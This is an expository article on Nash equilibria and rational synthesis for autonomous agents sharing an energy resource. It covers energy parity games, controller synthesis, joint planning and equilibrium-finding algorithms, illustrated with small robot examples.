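# Nash equilibria as a specification for autonomous agents that share resources

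## The basic model of agents, goals and a shared store

In computer science, a specification is a statement of what a system must do, precise enough that a program can check a design against it or construct a design that meets it. A specification for one robot working alone is usually easy to agree on. For example, the robot must reach the loading bay without hitting anyone or running out of charge. When several robots with different owners or tasks share one battery, it is no longer obvious what counts as correct behavior for the whole system. A run that delivers the courier's parcel may leave the cleaning robot stranded, and a run that suits the warehouse may require one robot to use charge on someone else's task.

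One answer comes from rational synthesis, a branch of the theory of games on graphs. The engineer looks for a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no agent can do better by changing its own strategy alone) in which the joint behaviour meets the engineer's own objective and never exhausts the battery. *Energy sensitive rational synthesis* (Condurache, Dima and colleagues, 2019) sketched a model for this, and *Rational Synthesis in the Commons with Careless and Careful Agents* (Condurache, Dima and colleagues, 2021) developed it. The resource, called energy in the model, stands for anything held in common that a single number can measure, such as water, coal or a fish stock. Any agent can draw on it, and what one agent takes may leave too little for another. Elinor Ostrom had already documented many communities that manage such commons without ruining them. The 2021 algorithms are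 meant to help engineers do something similar, by recommending to all the agents a behaviour that none of them has an individual reason to reject.

### Arena, play and strategy

The model is a game on a graph. The graph, called the arena, has a finite number of states, and its edges are the possible moves from one state to the next. Each state belongs to exactly one agent, who chooses the next edge whenever the game is there. Condurache, Jitaru and colleagues (2022), in *Careful Autonomous Agents in Environments With Multiple Common Resources*, write an arena as

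$$\mathcal{G} = \langle S,\ (S_1 \uplus \dots \uplus S_n),\ s_0,\ P,\ E,\ AP,\ \ell \rangle ,$$

where $S$ is the set of states, $S_i$ is the part of it that belongs to agent $i$, $s_0$ is the starting state, $P$ is the set of agents and $E$ is the set of edges. The last two items attach labels to states: $AP$ is a list of basic facts such as "docked" or "delivered", and $\ell$ gives the facts that hold in each state.

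A state describes everything that matters at one moment, so it covers all the robots at once. Two robots on a floor of ten cells, with a marker for whose turn it is, give 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 states. Three robots give 3,000. Taking turns is also a simplification. If two real robots can reach for the same plug at the same instant, the modeller has to decide which one moves first.

A play is an infinite path through the arena from the starting state. Tasks that finish also fit this definition, because a final state can have an edge back to itself, which the play then follows forever. A history is a finite initial part of a play. A strategy for agent $i$ is a function that takes every history ending in one of $i$'s states and returns a next state that can be reached from there by a single edge. Since a strategy can depend on the whole history and not just the current state, an agent may hand over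 the battery if the other robot has behaved well so far and refuse if it hasn't.

A strategy profile contains one strategy for each agent. Nothing in the model is random, so a profile determines exactly one play. The play starts at $s_0$, and at each state the owner makes the move its strategy prescribes. We can therefore judge a profile by looking at a single path.

### Goals about whole plays

An agent's objective is the set of plays that count as success for it. Its payoff is 1 if the actual play is in the set and 0 if it is not. If a robot's objective is to eventually deliver a parcel, it gets the same payoff for delivering it after three moves as after three hundred, unless the engineer writes a deadline into the objective.

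Engineers often write such objectives in linear temporal logic, or LTL, a notation that Amir Pnueli introduced for reasoning about programs in 1977. It starts from the labels on the states and combines them with "not", "or" and two operators about time. $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at the next step. $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ means that $\psi$ holds at some point and $\varphi$ holds at every step before it. Two abbreviations do most of the work in practice: $\Diamond\varphi$, "eventually $\varphi$", is short for $\mathit{true}\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi$, and $\Box\varphi$, "always $\varphi$", is short for $\neg\Diamond\neg\varphi$. With these,

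- $\Diamond\,\mathit{delivered}$ means that the play reaches a state where the parcel is delivered;
- $\Box\,\neg\mathit{collision}$ means that it never reaches a state where robots collide;
- $\Box\Diamond\,\mathit{docked}$ means that, however far the play has gone, another visit to the dock still lies ahead. The robot docks infinitely often.

The formula $\Diamond\,\mathit{delivered}$ is a reachability objective, which requires the play to reach one of a given set of states at least once. The docking formula is a Büchi objective, which requires the play to visit a given set of states infinitely often.

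Parity objectives are more general, and theorists like them because they can represent every LTL formula, given enough extra states to track the formula's progress. The engineer gives each state a whole number, called its priority. A play succeeds if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. Suppose a patrol robot's ordinary states have priority 2, states where an alarm sounds have priority 1, and states where a technician resets the alarm have priority 0. If alarms eventually stop, the play succeeds, because the smallest recurring priority is 2, or 0 if the technician keeps resetting a silent alarm. If alarms continue forever, the play succeeds when resets also continue forever, because the smallest recurring priority is 0. It fails if the resets stop, because the smallest is then 1. These priorities therefore express "if alarms keep coming, so do resets". With only priorities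 0 and 1, a parity objective reduces to a Büchi objective.

Changing any finite beginning of a play does not affect whether it meets a parity objective. Reachability needs an adjustment to fit this pattern, because a single early visit is enough to meet it. The usual approach is to have the state record that the visit has happened. The play then stays in "visited" states forever, and the objective becomes a Büchi one.

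### The shared store

A battery is less forgiving about beginnings. In the model every edge carries an integer, positive if the move adds to the shared store and negative if it drains it. (The papers call this integer a cost, though with their signs a positive cost is a gain.) The level after a history $s_0 s_1 \dots s_m$ is the running sum

$$\sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \mathsf{cost}(s_i, s_{i+1}),$$

and the requirement is that this sum be at least zero after every history along the play. In 2019 Condurache and colleagues called a play with this property feasible. Zero is allowed; below zero is not, even for one step. The order of moves therefore matters. Gaining 2 and then spending 2 is fine from an empty store, while spending 2 and then gaining 2 fails, although both end at the same level.

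The level starts at zero. An extra edge worth +5 at the front models a battery that begins with five units. In the basic version the store has no upper limit, although a real battery does.

All agents share one store. If a robot spends an hour charging, the units it adds are not reserved for it, and the next robot to move can spend them. Condurache and colleagues noted in 2021 that some earlier work on games with both temporal and quantitative goals gave each player a private resource. This problem does not arise in those games.

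The model allows moves that use more energy than the battery holds. An agent may choose any edge out of its state, including one that takes the level to −1, and the result is still a play, though not a feasible one. A careless agent counts its temporal goal as met even on such a play, while a careful agent also requires the play to be feasible. The LTL formulas can't express feasibility by themselves, since they refer to labels on a finite set of states and the level can rise without bound.

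### Two robots and one battery

A small game, simplified from a three-agent example that Condurache and colleagues used in 2021, shows how agents, goals and a shared store fit together. Robot A starts at a shared battery that is empty. It can charge the battery by 1 unit as often as it likes, or use 1 unit to hand over to robot B. B then makes either A's delivery, which uses 1 unit, or its own, which uses 2. The run ends after either delivery.

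| State | Who moves | Move | Change in the battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* (start) | A | charge, stay at *a* | +1 |
| *a* | A | hand over, go to *b* | −1 |
| *b* | B | make A's delivery, go to *done-A* | −1 |
| *b* | B | make B's delivery, go to *done-B* | −2 |
| *done-A*, *done-B* | either | stay | 0 |

Robot A's objective is $\Diamond\,\textit{done-A}$ and robot B's is $\Diamond\,\textit{done-B}$. The system objective, which is what the engineer wants from the joint behaviour, is that A makes its delivery and the play never exhausts the battery. No play reaches both final states, so A and B can't both succeed.

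Suppose A charges $k$ times and then hands over. The level climbs from 0 to $k$, one unit at a time, and the hand-over takes it down by one. B therefore receives

$$k - 1$$

units. With three charges the level runs 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, and B has 2 units to work with. With one charge B receives an empty battery. With none, the hand-over itself takes the level to −1 before B has done anything.

A's strategy is either a choice of $k$ or to charge for ever, in which case nobody delivers anything. B moves only once, after seeing how often A charged, so its strategy is a rule that assigns a delivery to every possible $k$. One such rule is "Always make A's delivery." Another is "Make A's delivery if A charged exactly twice, and otherwise my own." If B uses the second rule and A's strategy is to charge three times, the profile yields the play in which A charges three times and hands over, and B then makes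 its own delivery with the last 2 units.

B cannot charge the battery, A cannot take the turn back after handing over, and neither can pay the other. A can influence B only through the number of units it leaves in the battery.

### How hard the questions are

Whether a game has a suitable strategy profile is a yes-or-no question, which a program has to answer from a written description of the arena, the integers and the objectives. Complexity classes sort such questions by the time or memory that the worst inputs require as the length $n$ of the description grows. PTIME contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$ steps. A problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time, however long it takes to find the proof. PSPACE contains the problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, with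 no separate limit on time. 2EXPTIME allows a doubly exponential number of steps, $2^{2^{p(n)}}$ for some polynomial $p$. If $p(n) = n$, that is about 4 billion steps at $n = 5$ and 18 billion billion at $n = 6$. Each of these classes includes the ones before it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, which makes it one of the hardest in the class. Undecidable problems are outside all of these classes, because no algorithm answers them correctly on every input, however long it runs.

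Battery levels affect these measurements because the integers in the description are in binary. A gain of one million takes only 20 binary digits, so a short description can involve levels exponentially larger than its length.

The classes differ in how much they prove about running time. The doubly exponential lower bounds are unconditional. Constructing a controller from an LTL formula is 2EXPTIME-complete, and mathematicians have proved that some problems in 2EXPTIME really do need doubly exponential time, so every complete problem for the class needs it too. No cleverer algorithm will get around that in the worst case. (Short formulas may still be manageable.)

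NP-completeness is a weaker verdict. It proves no exponential running time, because nobody has shown that NP contains anything outside PTIME. For years researchers filled the gap with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for $n$ variables that satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c > 0$. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it. Lance Fortnow, in the blog Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the new running time for $n$ variables and $m$ conditions as

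$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\; 2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})},$$

where the exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a second refutation, with a proof formalised for the checker Lean.

The refutation changes less for an engineer than it might seem to. Fortnow points out that the algorithm does not carry over to all of NP, since translating other problems into 3-SAT can add too many variables. A week later, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he noted that P versus NP is still open and predicted that no version of the algorithm will ever beat current solvers. Szeider's calculation in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* supports this prediction. By that calculation, OpenAI's method amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions, which covers anything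 that fits in a computer. Older statements of the form "this problem needs exponential time, assuming the hypothesis" have lost their support, though some of them may still be true.

A basic step in many of the algorithms is to decide whether one agent can force its parity objective while all the others work against it. In 2021 Condurache and colleagues could show only that this problem is in both NP and co-NP, the class where every "no" has a short proof. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming* (Kalai, November 2026) reported a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, in which two opponents see each other's moves and chance also plays a part. Parity games translate into these games in polynomial time, so this step is now in PTIME.

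## Controller synthesis and joint planning

Suppose an engineer writes the software for robot A but has no control over robot B. The cautious approach is controller synthesis, in which a program constructs a strategy for A that works whatever B does. An engineer who controls both robots can use joint planning, which is much easier. The engineer picks a good play and has each robot follow its part. Algorithms that compute equilibria use both methods as components.

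### Church's problem

In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church posed the problem of constructing a circuit automatically from a specification. The circuit reads an endless stream of inputs and has to produce each output without knowing the inputs still to come. Finkbeiner, in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, takes as his example an arbiter, a circuit that shares one communication bus between two clients. Client 1 asks for the bus with a signal $R_1$ and the arbiter grants it with a signal $G_1$, and likewise for client 2. The specification has three parts:

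$$\Box\,\neg(G_1 \wedge G_2), \qquad \Box(R_1 \rightarrow \Diamond G_1), \qquad \Box(R_2 \rightarrow \Diamond G_2).$$

The specification requires that the arbiter never grant the bus to both clients at once and that every request eventually get a grant. A circuit that ignores the requests and grants the bus to each client in turn meets this specification, though it may not be what the engineer had in mind.

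Büchi and Landweber solved Church's problem in 1969 by treating it as a game. In every round the environment chooses the inputs and the system chooses the outputs. The system wins if the infinite record of these choices satisfies the specification, and otherwise the environment wins, so the game is zero-sum. A winning strategy succeeds against every strategy of the opponent. If the system has one, that strategy is the controller, and Büchi and Landweber proved that finite memory is enough to carry it out.

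At first, work on synthesis from temporal logic ignored the opponent. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, recalls that around 1981 Wolper and Emerson each counted a specification as realizable if it was satisfiable, that is, if at least one run met it. Such designs work only when the environment cooperates fully. For example, many runs satisfy the requirement that a signal be on now exactly when a request will arrive later, but a circuit would need information about the future to guarantee it. In 1988 Roni Rosner argued that a synthesised module should meet its specification in every possible environment, including a hostile one. His work with Pnueli, published in 1989, is the basis of controller synthesis from LTL.

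### From a formula to a controller

In its modern form the method has four steps.

1. A program translates the LTL formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads a play one state at a time and accepts it if the machine passes through certain accepting states infinitely often. Each state of the automaton stands for a set of subformulas that the rest of the play still has to satisfy. The number of such sets grows exponentially with the length $n$ of the formula, so the automaton can have $2^{O(n)}$ states.
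2. The program makes the automaton deterministic, so that every play takes it through exactly one sequence of states. An automaton with $m$ states can grow to $2^{O(m \log m)}$ states in the process.
3. It combines the deterministic automaton with the arena. A position in the new game consists of a state of the arena and a state of the automaton, and the automaton supplies the priorities. The result is a parity game.
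4. It solves the parity game. The winner of a parity game always has a strategy without memory, which fixes one move for each position. The controller therefore only has to keep track of the automaton's state and look up the move.

The second step matters because a nondeterministic automaton may have to guess how the play will continue. Take the objective that alarms eventually stop, $\Diamond\Box\neg\mathit{alarm}$. A nondeterministic automaton can check it by switching, at some moment, into a state that allows no further alarm. If a complete play satisfies the objective, some switching moment is correct. In a game, however, the environment can see the switch and sound the alarm afterwards. A deterministic automaton avoids this problem because its state depends only on the play so far.

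The first two steps together make the complexity doubly exponential, because $m$ is already exponential in $n$. If the first automaton has 1,024 states and we take the constant hidden in the $O$ to be 1, the second can have $2^{10{,}240}$ states, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Pnueli thought the result had discouraged work on the subject for a long time. A faster algorithm for parity games speeds up only the fourth step, and by then the game is already doubly exponential in size.

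Simple objectives avoid most of this. For reachability, a program can work directly on the arena and compute a set called the attractor. The program starts with the target states, then adds every state where A moves and at least one edge leads into the set, and every state where B moves and all edges lead into the set. It repeats this until nothing changes. A can force a visit to the target from exactly the states in the final set.

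In the two-robot game the target is *done-A*. The computation does not add state *b*, because *b* belongs to B and has an edge to *done-B*. It does not add state *a* either, because *a* has edges only to itself and to *b*. The computation therefore ends with *done-A* alone, so A has no winning strategy.

The number of charges makes no difference, because B can always respond to the hand-over by making its own delivery. If A has left it only 1 unit, that delivery takes the battery to −1, which violates the system objective a second time. A hostile B has no reason to avoid this. If A never hands over, its parcel stays where it is.

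### Adding the battery

In general, the controller must meet its temporal objective while keeping the battery level from falling below zero, and these goals can conflict. *Energy Parity Games* (Chatterjee and Doyen, 2010) studies zero-sum games of this kind. The controller starts with an initial credit $c_0$ instead of an empty battery, and wins a play if it satisfies its parity objective and the level never falls below zero. The initial credit problem is to decide whether any finite $c_0$ lets the controller win. From here on, $n$ is the number of states, $d$ is the number of priorities, and $W$ is the largest absolute change in level on any edge. Chatterjee and Doyen proved that if some finite credit is enough, then $(n-1)\cdot W$ is enough. In the two-robot game, no finite credit is enough for A, because a hostile B can win even without the battery constraint.

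A small example of my-robot-alone type shows why the controller needs memory.

An inspection robot with no opponent moves between three places in a row: a work site, a corridor and a charger. It must visit the site infinitely often. Each move between neighbouring places drains 10 units, and each turn at the charger adds 1. Starting from the site, the robot needs a credit of 20 to reach the charger. The trip to the site and back then drains 40, so it must charge for 40 turns before it leaves. The arena's state does not change during those turns, so a robot whose strategy depends only on the current state either leaves the charger at once and runs out of energy, or stays there forever and never returns to the site. The robot has to count from 0 to 40, which takes 41 memory values. Chatterjee and Doyen's general version, with $n$ places in a row and a drain of $W$ per move, needs $2(n-1)\cdot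 W + 1$ memory values.

Against an opponent, the controller also alternates between gaining energy and using it. Chatterjee and Doyen first show that a winning controller always has a memoryless strategy under which, whatever the opponent does, every loop either gains energy, or breaks even and has an even smallest priority. The controller follows this strategy until the energy level has risen by $(n-1)\cdot W$. If the smallest priority in the game is even, the controller then has enough energy to force a visit to a state with that priority, wherever such a visit can be forced, because it takes at most $n-1$ moves. Afterwards it returns to the memoryless strategy. If the level never rises far enough, the loops eventually all break even and have even smallest priorities, so the play still meets the parity objective.

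From some positions the controller cannot force the visit. There it plays a smaller game without that priority, using the same method and a new counter. Each counter has to follow the level up and down over a range of about $2nW$ values. Only the even priorities need one, and they are about half of the $d$ priorities, so the total comes to at most

$$n \cdot d \cdot W .$$

The bound is exponential in the length of the description, because $W$ is written in binary, but it is finite. The battery level can rise without limit, but the bound lets an algorithm stop tracking it beyond a certain point. Condurache and colleagues rely on this in their 2019 method for finding equilibria.

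The opponent needs no memory. If it can defeat the controller, it can do so with one fixed move in each of its states, as B does by always making its own delivery. Such a strategy is short enough to serve as a proof that the controller loses. Chatterjee and Doyen also found short proofs for the cases where the controller wins, which puts the initial credit problem in both NP and co-NP.

### One planner for all the agents

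Joint planning gives every state in the arena to the same player, so the planner has no opponent and only has to find one good play. Chatterjee and Doyen solve the initial credit problem for this case in polynomial time, by searching for a part of the graph where the play can circulate for ever and meet the parity objective without a net loss of energy. Joint planning also removes the second exponential for LTL objectives, because the planner decides the future itself and can switch the automaton at the right moment, then make sure no alarm follows.

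For the two robots, the planner has A charge $k$ times and hand over, then B make A's delivery. The battery ends at $k-2$, so the plan works when $k \ge 2$. The level runs 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 with $k=2$, but the delivery would take it to −1 with $k=1$.

*Synthesis of Cost-Optimal Multi-Agent Systems for Resource Allocation* (Timm and Botha, 2022) applies joint planning to computers that share equipment. The resources are items that an agent borrows and returns, unlike the charge in a battery. Each goal specifies which types of resource an agent must hold together, for how long, and by what deadline. In each round, every agent requests an item, releases what it holds, or idles. If two agents request the same item in the same round, neither gets it. The planner looks for a joint strategy that meets all the agents' goals at the lowest total price for the items they use.

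Timm and Botha turn this into a logical formula. Its hard conditions, which every solution must satisfy, describe the rules and the goals. Each item also has a soft condition, "this item is never used", weighted by the item's price. A Max-SAT solver then finds the cheapest plan by satisfying all the hard conditions and maximizing the total weight of the soft conditions it satisfies.

Their small example has three agents and three types of item, priced at 1, 2 and 3, with two items of each type. A plan found without regard to price uses five items and costs 10. The optimal plan costs 7. In that plan, agent 2 starts one round later and takes over an item of the most expensive type after agent 1 releases it, so the system needs only one such item. On a randomly generated problem with ten agents and six types, the solver took 54.3 seconds and found a plan costing 10, compared with 21 when optimisation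 was switched off. This is a single random instance, so the size of the saving may not be typical.

The cheaper plan also relies more on the agents obeying it. Agent 1 could keep the expensive item until the end and still meet both of its own goals. This would do no harm under the plan costing 10, because agent 2 uses a different item. Under the plan costing 7, the engineer doesn't buy that second item, so agent 2 would miss its deadline. Agent 1 neither gains nor loses by keeping the expensive item, so it has no incentive to release it.

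### Agents that are neither hostile nor obedient

Controller synthesis assumes nothing about the other agents beyond the moves the arena allows them. It is the right choice when their goals are unknown or opposed to the engineer's, or when a failure would be too serious to risk, as with pedestrians, weather, faulty hardware or attackers. However, a winning strategy often doesn't exist. Pnueli gives the example of an arbiter that shares a resource between two clients, each of which keeps it until choosing to release it. No arbiter can guarantee service to both, because a client that never releases the resource shuts the other out forever.

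An engineer can get around this by adding an assumption to the specification, such as that every client eventually releases what it holds. For the two robots, the equivalent would be that B always makes A's delivery. Charging twice would then be a good controller for A, but only because the engineer has assumed the one thing that was in doubt.

Joint planning is the right choice when one operator writes the software for every robot, the robots can be relied on to run it, and they share what they know. In the model used here, every agent sees the whole history, so a team of obedient agents can act as one player. Pnueli and Rosner showed that this fails when the agents observe different things. Finkbeiner explains that with an environment and as few as two independent processes, no algorithm can decide in general whether suitable controllers exist, even though the processes all work towards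 the same specification.

Robots with different owners fit neither description. Alluwaym, Main and Schewe (2026) point out in *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games* that treating every component as a competitor may be too restrictive because it rules out cooperation. Brice's doctoral thesis, *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2024–25), likewise reserves zero-sum games for an unpredictable environment and uses multiplayer games when systems have their own objectives.

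Neither calculation used robot B's own objective, $\Diamond\,\textit{done-B}$. Controller synthesis replaced it with the objective of making A fail, and so rejected every $k$. Joint planning ignored it, and so accepted both two charges and three. These cases differ for B, because after three charges it holds the 2 units its delivery needs, while after two it holds only 1 and could make the delivery only by exhausting the battery. Whether B would do so depends on its objective.

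## Nash equilibrium as a specification

A Nash equilibrium accounts for every agent's objective, including robot B's. The idea is easiest to see without the battery, so suppose for now that energy is unlimited and B can make either delivery on any of its turns.

### Profitable deviations

Let $\sigma = (\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n)$ be a strategy profile, and let $(\sigma_{-i},\tau)$ be the same profile except that agent $i$ alone switches to the strategy $\tau$. Write $\mathsf{play}(\sigma)$ for the play that $\sigma$ produces and $\mathsf{Win}_i$ for the set of plays that meet agent $i$'s objective. The profile is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent $i$ and every strategy $\tau$ that $i$ could use instead,

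$$\mathsf{play}(\sigma_{-i},\tau)\in \mathsf{Win}_i \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathsf{play}(\sigma)\in \mathsf{Win}_i .$$

In a Nash equilibrium, any agent that could win by switching strategies already wins. An agent with a payoff of 1 can't do better, so we only have to check whether any losing agent could win by switching.

In the two-robot game, if A hands over and B makes A's delivery, the profile is not an equilibrium, because B loses and could win by making its own delivery. If B always makes its own delivery, A loses whatever it does, and the profile is an equilibrium for every number of charges $k$. It is still an equilibrium if A charges forever, even though both robots then lose, because A cannot win by handing over and B never gets a turn. With unlimited energy, A's parcel is not delivered in any equilibrium, because B would always prefer to make its own delivery.

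Often the engineer controls one of the agents, called agent 0, and agent 0's objective $\varphi_0$ is the system objective. Agent 0 runs the software it was given, so it keeps to its strategy even if deviating would be profitable. A profile is a 0-fixed equilibrium if no agent other than agent 0 has a profitable deviation. Every Nash equilibrium is 0-fixed, but the converse fails. Let A be agent 0, and recall the profile in which A charges three times and B makes A's delivery only after exactly two charges. B wins, so the profile is 0-fixed, but it is not a Nash equilibrium because A could have won by charging twice. When agent 0 wins, the two notions coincide, because a winner has no profitable deviation.

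### Four questions about equilibria

Turn-based games with parity or LTL objectives always have a Nash equilibrium, so an engineer learns nothing about the design by checking that one exists. In *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Infinite Multiplayer Games*, Ummels (2008) pointed out that the existing algorithm for computing an equilibrium could return one in which every agent loses, even when the same game has another in which every agent wins. He therefore let the user specify which agents must win and which must lose.

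Cooperative rational synthesis asks whether some equilibrium meets the system objective. Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig (2009), in *Rational Synthesis*, introduced the problem for LTL objectives. With agents $1,\dots,k$ as the environment, the question is whether

$$\exists \sigma_0\, \exists \sigma_1 \dots \exists \sigma_k:\quad \sigma \text{ is a 0-fixed equilibrium and } \mathsf{play}(\sigma) \text{ satisfies } \varphi_0 .$$

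The engineer installs $\sigma_0$ and recommends the other strategies to the agents' owners.

Non-cooperative rational synthesis asks for a strategy that works in every equilibrium. Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi posed this version in 2014 and, in *Synthesis with rational environments* (2016), called it strong rational synthesis. The engineer now chooses only $\sigma_0$:

$$\exists \sigma_0\, \forall \sigma_1 \dots \forall \sigma_k:\quad \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a 0-fixed equilibrium, then } \mathsf{play}(\sigma) \text{ satisfies } \varphi_0 .$$

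Their file-sharing example shows how the two problems differ. Each of two agents has the goal of downloading infinitely often. The system lets an agent download only if the other agent uploaded in the previous step, and its goal is for both to upload infinitely often. Controller synthesis fails because a hostile agent can refuse to upload. Cooperative synthesis succeeds if the system recommends "tit for tat", in which each agent uploads once and then copies what the other did last. Both agents then achieve their goals, so neither has a reason to change. But it is also an equilibrium for neither agent ever to upload, because an agent that starts uploading alone helps only the other one. The non-cooperative problem therefore has no solution here.

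The appropriate version depends on whether the other agents will receive the recommendation and believe it. Fisman and colleagues compare the recommendation to a standard published by a body such as the IEEE. A programmer who implements a standard tends to assume that other programs implement it too, and if the standard is an equilibrium, the programmer has no incentive to depart from it. Kupferman and colleagues reply that the system sometimes cannot communicate with its environment. Even rational agents may then settle on an equilibrium that nobody recommended.

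Rational verification checks a design that already exists, though the term has several uses. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) uses it for checking whether an LTL property holds in some or in every equilibrium of a given system, which the paper's tool EVE does automatically. *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and omega-regular Objectives* (2024) uses it for checking that a given $\sigma_0$ solves the non-cooperative problem.

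The simplest task of this kind is to check one complete profile. Suppose each strategy is a machine with finite memory. A program runs the machines together until the combination of the arena's state and all the memories repeats, which determines the whole play and therefore who loses. For each loser, the program then keeps the other machines fixed and searches for a different sequence of moves that would let the loser win. If no loser has one, the profile is an equilibrium. Each search is fast relative to the size of the graph, but the graph has to cover every combination of memory values. Ten agents with four values each give more than a million combinations for every state of the arena.

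### Which plays can an equilibrium produce?

An algorithm cannot check every strategy profile, because there are infinitely many. Ummels showed that it can search for a play instead, and use the zero-sum games of controller synthesis to decide which plays are stable.

For each agent $i$, let $W_i$ be its winning region, the set of states from which $i$ can force its objective even if all the other agents combine against it. Parity games are determined, meaning that from every state one of the two sides has a winning strategy. So from any state outside $W_i$, the other agents have a joint strategy that makes $i$ lose, and this strategy needs no memory.

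For parity objectives, a play is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium exactly when it never visits the winning region of an agent that loses the play.

To see that the condition is necessary, suppose an equilibrium produces a play that passes through a state $s$ in $W_i$, but $i$ loses. Let $i$ behave as before until the play reaches $s$, and then switch to a strategy that wins from $s$. The play still reaches $s$ because $i$ changes nothing before then. From $s$ onwards, $i$ wins against any strategies the others use, including their strategies in the equilibrium. Since a parity objective does not depend on any finite beginning of the play, $i$ wins the whole play. This deviation is profitable, which contradicts the assumption that the profile was an equilibrium.

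For the other direction, we build a profile. Take a play $\pi$ in which no loser passes through its own winning region, and let all the agents follow $\pi$ until one deviates. Every state has one owner, so the others can see which agent $j$ deviated. They then switch permanently to the joint strategy that makes $j$ lose.

An agent that wins on $\pi$ gains nothing by leaving it. An agent $j$ that loses on $\pi$ can leave it only from a state $s$ that $j$ controls, and $s$ is outside $W_j$. The next state $t$ must also be outside $W_j$, because otherwise $j$ could have forced a win from $s$ by moving to $t$. The punishment therefore works from $t$, and $j$ loses whatever it does next. The profile is therefore an equilibrium with outcome $\pi$. In repeated games, game theorists call such threats trigger strategies.

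The result also explains why an equilibrium always exists. If every agent $i$ plays a single memoryless strategy that wins from all of $W_i$ and moves arbitrarily elsewhere, then any agent that enters its winning region goes on to win, so no losing agent ever entered its own. The resulting play is an equilibrium outcome, although the agents also need the punishments to keep it stable. Ummels also proved that if a randomised equilibrium exists in which certain agents surely win and others surely lose, then so does a deterministic one.

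The condition is the same for 0-fixed equilibria, except that it does not apply to agent 0. It must change for safety objectives such as $\Box\neg\mathit{collision}$, because a single collision violates the objective permanently. *The Complexity of Rational Synthesis* (Condurache, Filiot and colleagues, 2016) therefore requires a loser to stay out of its winning region only until its first unsafe state.

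### From the condition to an algorithm

To find an equilibrium that meets a system objective, which we also take to be a parity objective, a program can proceed as follows.

1. For each agent $i$, solve the parity game between $i$ and all the others. This gives $W_i$ and the punishment to use outside it.
2. Guess which agents lose.
3. Delete every state in the winning region of a guessed loser. If the starting state goes, the guess was wrong.
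4. In the remaining graph, search for a loop that can be reached from the start, on which the system objective holds, the intended winners win and the guessed losers lose.
5. Return the path to the loop, the loop, and the punishments.

The fourth step uses a method due to Emerson and Lei to avoid checking the graph's loops one by one, which could take exponential time because there can be exponentially many. The program splits the graph into its largest strongly connected parts, meaning sets of states that can all reach one another. (A single state counts only if it has an edge to itself.) If a route keeps visiting every state in a part, the smallest priority in the part decides whether the route meets each objective. If that priority is odd for an intended winner, or even for a guessed loser, no suitable loop in the part can include a state with that priority, so the program deletes those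 states and splits what is left. It stops when a part passes every test or when nothing remains. Every failed test deletes at least one state, so there are at most as many failures as states.

### A courier and a sweeper

Consider a courier and a sweeper on a floor with five places.

| State | Who moves | Next state | What happens there |
|---|---|---|---|
| *hall* (start) | courier | *hall*, *gate* or *shaft* | nothing |
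| *gate* | sweeper | *hall* or *bay* | delivery |
| *shaft* | sweeper | *hall* or *store* | delivery |
| *bay* | sweeper | *hall* | sweeping |
| *store* | sweeper | *store* | sweeping |

The courier wants deliveries infinitely often, $\Box\Diamond\mathit{delivery}$, and the sweeper wants to sweep infinitely often, $\Box\Diamond\mathit{sweeping}$. The engineer wants deliveries to continue but the dust to settle eventually:

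$$\Box\Diamond\,\mathit{delivery}\;\wedge\;\Diamond\Box\,\neg\mathit{sweeping}.$$

The courier can win from *hall*, *gate* and *bay*. It always goes from *hall* to *gate*, and wherever the sweeper moves next, the play returns to *hall*. The sweeper can win from *store*, where it sweeps forever, and from *shaft*, where it can move to *store*. It cannot win from anywhere else, because the courier can wait in *hall*.

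The system objective requires the courier to win and the sweeper to lose, so the right guess in step 2 is that only the sweeper loses. Step 3 deletes *shaft* and *store*. The remaining three states are strongly connected, but a loop through *bay* would make the sweeper win, so the program deletes *bay* and finds the loop between *hall* and *gate*.

For a joint planner, the loop between *hall* and *shaft* would be equally good, since it also has a delivery every second move and no sweeping. But from *shaft*, the sweeper could go to *store* and achieve its goal forever. From *gate*, it can leave the loop only by going to *bay*, and it then depends on the courier for another chance.

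In the equilibrium, the courier goes to *gate* as long as the sweeper returns directly to *hall*. If the sweeper ever goes to *bay*, the courier stays in *hall* from then on. The sweeper would get one round of sweeping but still lose, so it has no profitable deviation. But carrying out this threat would also end the courier's own deliveries, so the courier might not do it. Subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter notion, rules out such non-credible threats.

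### When every equilibrium must qualify

Now suppose the engineer controls the courier, so the threat is certain. This settles the cooperative problem but not the non-cooperative one. The sweeper loses against the courier's strategy whatever it does, so it has no profitable deviation from returning to *hall* or from going to *bay* on the first day. The profile in which it goes to *bay* is therefore also a 0-fixed equilibrium, and the deliveries stop under that profile.

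No other strategy for the courier helps. If the courier's strategy allows the sweeper to sweep for ever, the sweeper does so in every equilibrium. Otherwise, the sweeper's strategies are all equally bad for it, so the courier must succeed against every one of them, as in controller synthesis. The courier can't do this, because the sweeper can sweep after every delivery. Kupferman and colleagues acknowledge the general difficulty that, with win-or-lose payoffs, an agent that loses has no incentive to follow any particular strategy.

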